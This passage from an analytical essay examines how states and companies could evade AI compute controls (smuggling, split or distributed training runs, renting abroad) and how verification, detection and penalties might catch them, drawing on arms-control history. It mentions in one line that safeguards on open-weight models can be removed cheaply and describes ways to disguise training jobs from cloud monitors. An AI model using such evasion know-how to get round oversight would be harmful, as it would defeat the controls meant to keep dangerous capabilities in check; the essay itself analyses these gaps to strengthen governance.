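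Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of dangerous capability, but it doesn't help a violator catch up with the frontier, because leading companies use the same improvements with far more chips. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can therefore tolerate a larger leak than one that wants to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands.

### Starting from someone else's model

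A violator may not need to train from scratch, because anyone can download and modify open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, denying a group the chips to train its own hacking model delays its access to such capabilities by little more than half a year.

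The compute a violator saves by starting from an existing open model depends on how close that model is to the dangerous capability. Seferis and Fist point out that the saving is negligible if the capability appears only at 100 times the compute of current models. If training compute simply adds up, the saving is about 1% in that case, and half if the capability needs only twice as much compute. If the open model already has the capability, the violator only has to remove its safeguards, which researchers have shown can be easy and cheap. Another shortcut is distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers.

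Chip controls can do little to prevent training runs of around 10²³ FLOP. Rahman describes a proposed international agreement that would ban fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, above this level. The former US executive order used the same figure as its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Eighteen H100-equivalents could perform 10²³ operations in 90 days, so any realistic leak would be enough. Only the developer of the original model can do much to prevent such fine-tuning, by keeping the model closed or limiting who can use it.

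### Training spread over several sites

Frontier developers usually keep their chips together so the chips can exchange results after every training step, which makes the sites easy to find. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could use these methods to exceed existing legal thresholds with hardware spread across many small sites, though less efficiently than in one data centre.

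Rahman had to extrapolate from smaller published experiments because nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale. But developers already have a lawful reason to improve the methods, because spreading a run over several sites eases the strain on any one power grid. So the efficiency penalty will probably shrink.

Rahman recommends four countermeasures that don't depend on spotting one big building:

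- **Whistleblowers.** Every extra site needs staff, and any of them could report the operation.
- **Chip tracking.** A record of sales can show that one buyer, or several connected buyers, acquired far more chips than their declared sites contain.
- **Accounting records.** Investigators can follow the money for chips, rent and electricity even when each site looks ordinary.
- **Limits on clusters.** Owners would have to register any cluster above a set speed or amount of memory. Memory matters because speed alone is a poor guide to how useful a cluster is for training.

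More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of 50 sites had an independent 2% chance of being discovered during a run, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 64%. However, Rahman warns that investigators might not be able to prove that a discovered site belonged to a larger run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds challenge inspections, in which a party to an agreement can demand to see a suspicious site. MIRI, where Rahman works, judges that combining such methods makes it highly unlikely that an operation would stay secret. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion because it has drafted its own agreement, and nobody has tested the combination. But the reasoning is sound for countries that accept inspectors. It doesn't apply to chips smuggled into a country that refuses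 inspectors, where detection would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and defectors.

### Detecting workloads that developers have split

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect a large run that a customer has split into jobs below the reporting threshold, if five assumptions hold:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies can measure each job's computing, data traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code.
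- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports of large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months.

The method has two stages. First, a program compares each job with limits on its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. It labels a job "training" if all three are above the limits and "potentially training" if only some are. The limit on total operations is set low, perhaps 10²⁴ when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, to catch the pieces of a larger run. A second program then adds up all the suspicious jobs from one customer, whether they ran one after another or at the same time while exchanging data. If their total operations or overall speed is too high, the company inspects the customer.

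The paper tests the method by argument, not experiment. Splitting a run into a sequence of jobs doesn't help the developer, because the program adds the pieces together. The developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but can't remove the computing that training needs. Parallel jobs normally exchange enough data, in a regular enough pattern, to be detected. The method fails if separate groups can train almost independently and combine their results at the end.

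Seferis and Fist considered that failure unlikely because the experiments they knew of used small models and only 32 chips. Research on distributed training has since advanced, so their argument is now less reassuring.

The program's speed limit would also restrict many honest customers. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that nobody under it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the full rated speed of about 530 H100-equivalents. Many ordinary AI companies rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections on the grounds that few companies can afford frontier training, but this limit would apply to far more companies. As algorithms improve, the limit would have to fall further.

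The know-your-customer assumption is probably the weakest. The program adds up jobs by customer, and smugglers have shown that new companies are cheap to create. Reliable identity checks therefore matter at least as much as the detection software. Report sharing is only partly in place and would have to include cloud companies in countries with different laws.

A less optimistic game-theoretic study that RAND published in June 2025 found large gaps in monitoring by operation counts alone. A count can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, and it works only if someone adds up all the pieces of a run. Seferis and Fist avoid part of this problem by also measuring speed and data traffic. The two results are compatible because counting operations is a weak check by itself but improves if cloud companies also know what the machines are doing and who is paying for them. Nobody has yet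 tested the improved version on real customers who were trying to evade it.

### Renting compute abroad

A developer doesn't need to smuggle or disguise anything if the rules let it rent the chips, as US rules generally let Chinese companies do until November 2026. Renting enough chips for a large run would also cost much less than buying them. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, renting 18,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $78 million. Buying the same number of smuggled chips at $50,000 each would cost $900 million, although the buyer would own them afterwards.

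The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes three advantages of leaving cloud access open. The US government can see some of what Chinese technology companies are doing, American companies keep their customers, and the government can still cut off access later. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would instead treat remote access as an export. If the Commerce Department wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to check that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed.

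Washington has since chosen tighter rules, with the November 2026 export rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies and the licensing requirement in the defence bill. They narrow the legal rental route, which was wide open, but may also push some customers from rented chips to smuggled ones.

For harms that require a single training run, rented chips have a major advantage over smuggled chips in Shenzhen because the cloud company can switch them off. If it notices a forbidden run after a month, it can end the run before the model is finished. This advantage exists only if the company knows its customer and watches for large jobs, since otherwise it would supply the compute without noticing the run.

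### When a leak is tolerable

A leak is tolerable, for harms that need one run, as long as the compute one violator can gather in one place is less than the run needs. Let K be the number of H100-equivalents the violator can gather, T the number of seconds before someone stops the run, and N the FLOP needed for the dangerous capability. At 35% utilisation, each H100-equivalent performs about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the condition is

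K × 7 × 10¹⁴ × T < N

If nobody is likely to find the cluster, T is how long the violator is willing to wait. If the violator trains over several sites, K has to include every site they can link, minus the efficiency lost in linking them. K also includes rented chips. If the violator starts from an existing model, N is only the additional compute.

Suppose a violator can gather 5,000 H100-equivalents, officials would need 180 days to find and stop the run, and the dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The violator could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, too few for the training run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same chips would be enough in less than seven months. Cutting the time to discovery to 90 days would postpone that date by almost eight months, the same as halving the number of chips.

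By this test, the leak to China was already large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Stopping the leak completely wouldn't prevent such a run, because Huawei's Horinger site can do one with Chinese chips. Enforcement can still prevent one by a group with no legal supply. The authorities would have to keep the group's largest cluster below about 18,000 H100-equivalents if they could stop a run within 90 days, or below about 3,000 if stopping it took 18 months.

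## Can states rely on verification that misses some cheating?

States already rely on verification that misses some cheating. No arms control treaty can catch every violation, but governments have signed dozens because they expected to detect any cheating big enough to matter in time to respond. This reasoning applies less well to AI agreements. Satellites can find most very large data centres but may miss smaller or deliberately hidden ones. A finished training run leaves no trace for inspectors to find, and nobody has settled what would happen to a powerful state that cheated.

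### Effective verification

The United States has traditionally called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives this definition and adds that no verification regime can remove all doubt.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In its first 11 months, American inspectors visited Russian sites 16 times and Russian inspectors visited American sites 17 times. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), US officials judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.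 Without inspections, they relied on satellites and other remote methods.

The uncertainty in "may have" hardly matters for effective verification, because a few warheads above 1,550 give neither side an advantage it could use. It would be a failure if the aim were to find every violation. Certainty would have required inspectors to count the warheads on every missile all the time, which neither military would have accepted.

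The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggests testing a treaty by asking whether the verifier can outdo attempts at concealment, what the other side's record is, and whether remedies could reverse the damage in time. The question about remedies is the easiest to neglect because it doesn't involve satellites or inspectors.

The standard also leaves room for wishful thinking, because a government that wants to keep a treaty can call any violation insignificant. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War-era *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that American officials had wrongly assumed otherwise. By contrast, the foreword to a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass argues that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all.

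The effect of cheating depends on what the cheater already has. One more warhead makes little difference to a country with 1,550 but an enormous difference to a country with none.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build weapons, so it has to guard against even a first bomb. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. Its timeliness goal, the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion, is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

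| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency also sets a target probability of detection for each check, usually 90%, 50% or 20%, which determines how many items inspectors must measure. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty four canisters. Inspectors who measure 88 randomly chosen canisters have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. For a 50% chance they need to measure 32, and for a 20% chance only 11.

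The IAEA accepts that it will miss some cheating. A 20% chance of detection may be enough where the material is hard to use and other checks would probably catch what one check misses.

### One violation found in time and two found late

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted large radars that could guide a missile defence. In 1983, American satellites found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. According to Brookings, the Reagan administration pressed Moscow about the violation but kept to the treaty and went on negotiating new ones. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar before it worked.

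Verification succeeded here because the radar building was huge, unmistakable and slow to finish. Even so, the diplomatic response took six years. Heritage counted the radar as a militarily significant violation, but it never worked, so it can't have helped shoot anything down.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Iraq was also running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a rushed plan to make a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were checking. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the plan, and inspectors with much wider powers then uncovered the programme.

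The IAEA's sampling worked as designed in Iraq, but a 90% chance of noticing missing canisters does not help inspectors find an undeclared factory. The agency has since gained wider access to undeclared locations in many countries, and its swabs can reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it under a civilian-looking organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and American officials were suspicious but couldn't prove their case. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.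 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A treaty without verification thus failed to expose a very large violation for well over a decade. Inspections might not have proved the violation either, because many laboratories and fermenters can make either vaccines or weapons. AI inspections have the same problem, since permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips in the same buildings.

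### What follows detection?

The American strategist Fred Iklé thought that governments paid too much attention to finding violations and too little to how they would respond. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) examined why the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote that a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

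Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the cheater worse off than before. He summed up the cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheater gains if undetected and breaks even if caught.

The deterrence formula gives the same result. In the earlier example, a violation is worth 100 and costs 10 to hide. Suppose the chance of detection is 80%, and the injured states respond to every detected violation by cancelling the gain but impose no further penalty. The cheater keeps the 100 one time in five and always loses the 10, so cheating still yields an average profit of 10 despite the high chance of detection. If the injured states respond to only half of the violations they detect, the average profit rises to 50. If they instead respond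 to every detected violation by cancelling the gain and imposing a penalty of 50, the cheater loses 30 on average.

Punishment burdens the states that impose it, though. Iklé wrote that they must show they are ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He also expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) found Iklé's pessimism still relevant after forty years, although governments had created many more institutions for handling violations. Coalitions are hard to build because a violation rarely threatens everyone. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Allies also doubted American evidence, partly because in the 1980s Washington had failed to convince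 them that the Soviet Union was using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts adds that other governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

North Korea is the clearest case of detection failing to deter a state. In 1992 the IAEA found that the country's declaration of its plutonium didn't match the agency's samples. The American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring about a 1994 deal that froze the known programme. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

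A penalty can deter a state only if it affects that state. Fines and prison sentences don't, and cutting off American chips would be a weak threat against China, which already limits its own imports of them. Even certain detection won't deter cheating if the net gain exceeds every available penalty and nobody can take the gain away.

Restorative measures are also weaker for AI than for missiles. If a rival secretly trains a more powerful model, the injured state can cancel the strategic advantage by training one too. But if the treaty existed because such models are dangerous in themselves, a second one adds to the danger.

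### A significant quantity of compute

No agreement defines a significant quantity for compute, but one can be derived from the IAEA's reasoning. It would be the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run before anyone detected it and responded.

This number depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which cap the size of training runs. The table applies those four limits to hidden data centres of two sizes, again assuming that chips run at 35% of full speed. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents would complete a run at the limit in a year. That number is the significant quantity if detection and response together take a year.

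| Limit on a run | Proposals | Time with 10,000 hidden chips | Time with 100,000 hidden chips | Significant quantity for a one-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 40 hours | 4 hours | 45 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 17 days | 40 hours | 450 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 4.5 years | 165 days | 45,000 |

The strictest proposal would require inspectors to find 45 chips, which fit in six ordinary AI servers, while the loosest would give them a year to find a large data centre.

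A year is fairly optimistic for detecting and stopping a run, since the Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six. If governments could do both within a month, the significant quantity for a 10²⁷ FLOP limit would rise from 45,000 chips to about 540,000, so a faster response can make up for weaker detection.

A significant quantity is also harder to set for compute than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be about one bomb's worth in ten years, but better algorithms could cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, and the significant quantity would shrink accordingly. Chips are also reusable, so a state that hides 45,000 of them can finish one forbidden run this year and start another the next.

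Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study. Its classifier, a program that searches satellite images, recognised every AI data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to hide them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

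Sales records give another rough limit. Epoch AI had identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s held by one state, they would amount to about 22 significant quantities under the 10²⁷ limit. They almost certainly aren't, but that judgment is based on plausibility rather than inspection.

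On these figures, detection is good enough today for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP if nobody conceals anything, but far too weak for a limit of 10²⁵. In about 16 months, falling compute requirements would reduce the number of chips needed from 45,000 to below the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find.

Chips missing from declared sites are much easier to detect. As with tampered chips, checking a small random sample would probably expose a violation involving thousands of chips.

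### Why a forbidden run leaves no physical trace

Past AI training can be harder to detect than past uranium enrichment. Inspectors can find particles on the walls of a building years after uranium was enriched there, but a chip that trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that forecast the weather. The owner can erase the chip's memory, and the model fits on a few hard drives. Electricity bills may show that the machines were busy, but not what they were doing.

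Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips were running, and a reason to trust them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that operators declare every large job their chips performed. Sensors would estimate how much computing took place, for instance by measuring electricity use, and the declared jobs would have to add up to that total. The verifier would check the declarations by repeating a random sample of the jobs and comparing the results.

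Repeating a job exactly is difficult, partly because computers round numbers. Adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and chips don't always add in the same order. Baker and colleagues identified six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers and found a fairly simple way around each. They also calculated that storing the necessary data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model.

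The accounting still has a margin of error. If a country declares a million chips and the sensors are accurate to within 5%, the work of up to 50,000 chips could go undetected, which is more than the significant quantity for a 10²⁷ FLOP limit. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at plants that process plutonium in bulk. If a plant handles eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without the measurements showing it.

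*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings, away from military bases and other computers that use a lot of power. This makes electricity readings easier to interpret and inspectors less likely to see military secrets.

### How six imperfect layers combine

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers of verification. Each layer alone could in principle detect any large violation, meaning one that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

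| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a log of its own work | Depends on trustworthy chipmakers; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
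| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Several weak layers of verification can together detect most violations if the layers fail independently. Six layers that each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88% chance.

But the layers probably don't fail independently. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the violator uses a small, carefully chosen team that keeps quiet, and spies would find such a team harder to penetrate. Suppose a violator has a 50% chance of assembling a team that defeats all three personnel layers, and that each layer otherwise has an independent 60% chance of catching the violation. Each layer still catches 30% of violations on average, but together they catch 47%, compared with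 66% if they were fully independent.

The technical layers also share weaknesses. They all need secure software and hardware, and the same government might influence a country's chip designers, cloud companies and data centre operators. If the technical layers were as correlated as the personnel layers, and the two groups were independent, the six layers together would catch 72% of violations instead of 88%.

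The layers can also reinforce one another. A state that wants to defeat the chips' security features needs people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter a design, and any of them could reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues think this makes the technical layers less likely to fail.

A larger workforce makes it much more likely that someone will report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. For a team of 30, it would be 14%. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could shrink these teams, and AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

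The Soviet biological weapons programme is also a reason to doubt such calculations. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and a senior insider took well over a decade to come forward. Secrecy, fear and patriotism affected all of them, so their decisions to stay silent were not independent. Most worked in a closed country without a safe way to report anything. A treaty that guaranteed regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, as Baker and colleagues suggest, should make reporting more likely, but no comparable programme exists to test this.

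More layers don't help if they leave a gap. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared jobs really took place as described;
- checking that those jobs followed the rules;
- checking that declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- checking that no large hidden clusters exist.

A rational violator cheats in whatever way the verifier is worst at detecting, as Iraq did. If inspectors have a 90% chance of success at each of three tasks but a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful violator will hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it is 30%.

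A violator could also split a run, doing part of it in a hidden cluster and hiding the rest within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

The technical layers are not ready to use. Baker and colleagues judge that violators could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner. A near-term agreement would therefore rely mainly on the personnel layers, which would probably tend to fail together.

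### Hardware that rivals could both trust

The flexHEG design uses a sealed second processor to check what an AI chip does, which raises the question of who should make it when it is used between rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider having two hostile blocs each build a processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. If either bloc used a secret backdoor in its own processor, the other's would expose it. In their example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

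The two processors would still share any mistake in their common specification. Either bloc could also build its processor to disagree on purpose and lock the other side's chips. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger in letting one bloc build the processor for the other's chips. They think that approach suits the sealed enclosure better, because each bloc would want to build an enclosure its rival couldn't open.

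They also expect to need an international body, with registries of chip factories, chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies keep looking for violations. They accept that malicious groups could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute. Here they again apply the effective verification standard, judging that a small leak would not prevent control of the most powerful models. That judgment holds only while such models need a lot of compute.

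### Would the threat of sabotage deter a rival?

Research on detecting cheating covers how to respond to it in much less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss only detection. Baker and colleagues list possible reactions, including abandoning the agreement, sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centres.

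Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a more drastic answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power will allow a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI, because the rival could then dominate it or lose control of the technology. Each would rather sabotage the other's project, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

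The proposal addresses Iklé's problem. Because sabotage takes away the gain, it can deter a state that no fine or sanction would. But in the earlier example, a state that loses only the gain and its hiding costs is deterred only if the chance that sabotage comes in time is at least 90%. If an attack also destroyed equipment worth 50, a 60% chance would be enough.

Critics, including analysts at RAND and MIRI, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, relying on intelligence about work that looks like ordinary AI research. Suppose a strike would do the attacker 40 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, and stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 units. The attacker should strike once it is more than 40% sure the project is dangerous.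 At that level of confidence, up to 60% of its strikes would hit projects that were not dangerous, and each could start a war.

Sabotage may also fail. Developers save their progress regularly and are used to frequent interruptions, like those in Meta's Llama 3 run, so a covert attack would need to do far more damage than ordinary faults. Destroying half of a rival's chips would double the time left on a run but leave the partly trained model intact, if the rival had kept a copy elsewhere. Algorithmic improvements are even harder to destroy.

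The threat also changes how states build data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, advises an American government AI project to plan for sabotage and military threats from rivals. This is sensible for the project, but a state that expects attacks has good reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and keep their locations secret. These measures make verification harder and would make other states more suspicious.

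Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and a government planning a very large project in known buildings would have to take the risk seriously. The threat is weakest against a smaller hidden cluster, because a rival can't sabotage what it hasn't found. Verification is also weakest against hidden clusters, so the threat of sabotage adds little protection where an agreement needs it most.

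## Where do imperfect controls suffice, and where do they fail?

Imperfect hardware controls are good enough to slow a rival country, to make companies report their training runs, and to police a high cap on training between states that both want one. They are currently too weak to deter most chip dealers, though that could change. They can't reliably stop a secret run by a state that makes its own chips, and they do almost nothing about small groups that need only a handful of chips.

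### Five tests

These verdicts come from asking five questions about each use:

1. Does the harm grow with the amount of compute, or can a single run cause it?
2. Can a penalty reach the violator, and is it larger than the gain?
3. Are the authorities likely to detect the violation before the violator has secured the gain?
4. Does one successful evasion work for many chips, or does the violator have to repeat it for each one?
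5. Is the compute the violator needs large compared with the compute that leaks?

Electricity theft in British Columbia shows why the type of harm matters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, from some 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility compared the electricity flowing into parts of its network with what its meters recorded, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 H100s. This was a success for the utility, because every site it closes saves money, but it would have been a failure if each site had been training a dangerous model, because about 800 would have remained.

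The other four questions are about how a control works. A control can deter the violator, which takes either a penalty the violator fears or detection early enough to remove the gain. It can also leave the violator short of chips, which is easier when the violator needs many chips and has to evade the control on each chip separately. A control only has to do one of these, so a use can do badly on several questions and still get a good verdict.

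When a single run is enough to cause the harm, the control also has to work against everyone who tries. If the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each of ten groups, they have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten.

### Slowing a rival country

Export controls on China are useful even when some chips get through, mainly because the harm grows with the number of chips, so each chip kept out reduces it a little.

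American penalties don't reach the Chinese government or the dealers who sell inside China. Officials usually learn about a delivery afterwards, although a late discovery can still stop the next one, as it did with Megaspeed. A good smuggling route carries thousands of chips, so smugglers don't need a new route for each one. But to match American compute, China would need many times more chips than smugglers bring in.

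Catching more smugglers would only modestly delay China's accumulation of AI computing power. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China's total grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have, stopping half of the smuggling would have set it back a little over two months, and stopping all of it about five. The ban as a whole probably does more, since it also prevents purchases that nobody tries to replace by smuggling, but no one has measured how much.

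The controls therefore slow China without stopping it. Reducing the number of chips in circulation would help most, and that number depends more on what China can make or legally buy than on smuggling.

### Making companies obey domestic rules

The same enforcement can be good enough for reporting rules and too weak for training limits, because skipping a report does limited harm, while a company that breaks a ban on dangerous training could do a lot of harm with a single run.

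Companies buy or rent their chips legally, so they don't need smuggled ones, and one false declaration covers a whole run, however many chips it uses. A domestic rule can't cut off their compute, so it has to deter them from breaking it.

Detecting a training run before it ends looks feasible, at least in data centres that share their power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) measures how quickly a program can spot a training run that the operator tries to disguise. The program flagged every run within six hours against one kind of disguise, and 87% after a day against a harder kind. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, so the regulator would have most of the run left to act. The program also flags some other work that resembles training, so the regulator should make inquiries before imposing a penalty.

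Penalties are the weak part of enforcement. Rahman gives the maximum under California's SB 53 as $1 million. That is probably enough to enforce reporting, because reporting costs a large developer little and getting caught hiding a run would also damage its reputation. It is far too little to enforce a training limit. If a company gains $100 million from an illegal run, spends $10 million hiding it, and has a 50% chance of getting caught but keeps the gain either way, only a penalty above $180 million deters it.

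So the controls suffice for reporting rules but not yet for training limits. They would suffice for limits too if the penalty were heavier, and the most credible such penalty is losing access to new chips.

### Discouraging chip dealers

Deterring one dealer helps even if others carry on, because the harm grows with the number of chips smuggled. But American penalties don't reach dealers in Shenzhen, and most dealers get paid before the authorities act. A route that works once tends to work again, and a dealer can profit from a few hundred chips, far fewer than already get through unnoticed.

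On the earlier estimates, a dealer has roughly a 12% chance of being punished, but a fine of twice the goods' value deters a high-margin dealer only if that chance is at least 40%. Covering more chips would raise the chance of punishment most. In the earlier example of a location-checking scheme, covering every chip instead of 40% of them raised it from 16% to 40%, which is just enough.

Aarne and Petrie also think that simple location checks could deter illegal resale. The checks put pressure on the first, legal buyer, who has a reputation to protect and may want more chips next year, but not on a buyer who has already taken the chips somewhere the authorities can't reach.

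### Keeping a cap agreed between states

Two states that agree to cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP could enforce the cap fairly well with existing methods, provided both want it to last. By the earlier figures, a violator would need about 45,000 H100-equivalents to break that cap within a year. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be nearly unenforceable, because breaking it in the same time would take only about 450.

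The other questions matter less than the size of the cap, but they don't all favour the inspectors:

- A small breach does little harm if the cap only preserves a balance between rivals. If the models are dangerous in themselves, one run is enough.
- The main penalty is that the other side abandons the agreement, which may not outweigh the gain.
- Inspectors who visit declared sites regularly have a good chance of finding a violation during a long run, but a much smaller chance if the run is short.
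- A state has to break the seals on its declared chips one at a time, but a software flaw works on all of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay manageable even under a low cap. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. The search for hidden chips breaks down as the cap falls. Successful tracking makes the search easier, because inspectors need to look only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

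Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could report some of its declared chips as missing and move them to a secret site. This is plausible only if chips regularly go missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a country owns a million chips and 1% disappear each year through breakage and poor records. It could divert 10,000 a year without standing out and have its 45,000 in four and a half years. If only 0.1% normally disappear, the same diversion would take 45 years. Careful record-keeping may therefore strengthen such an agreement more than better satellites would.

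A cap that slows AI progress also gives cheaters more time, because a long run is only worth starting if a later one on better chips won't overtake it. In Rahman's formula, the longest run worth starting lasts 1/(h + s + i) years, where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates that is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes much slower growth under a strict treaty, which extends the limit to about two years. A cheater with two years needs only about a fifth as many chips for the same run. Fewer chips are easier to hide, but monitors also have about five times as long to find them.

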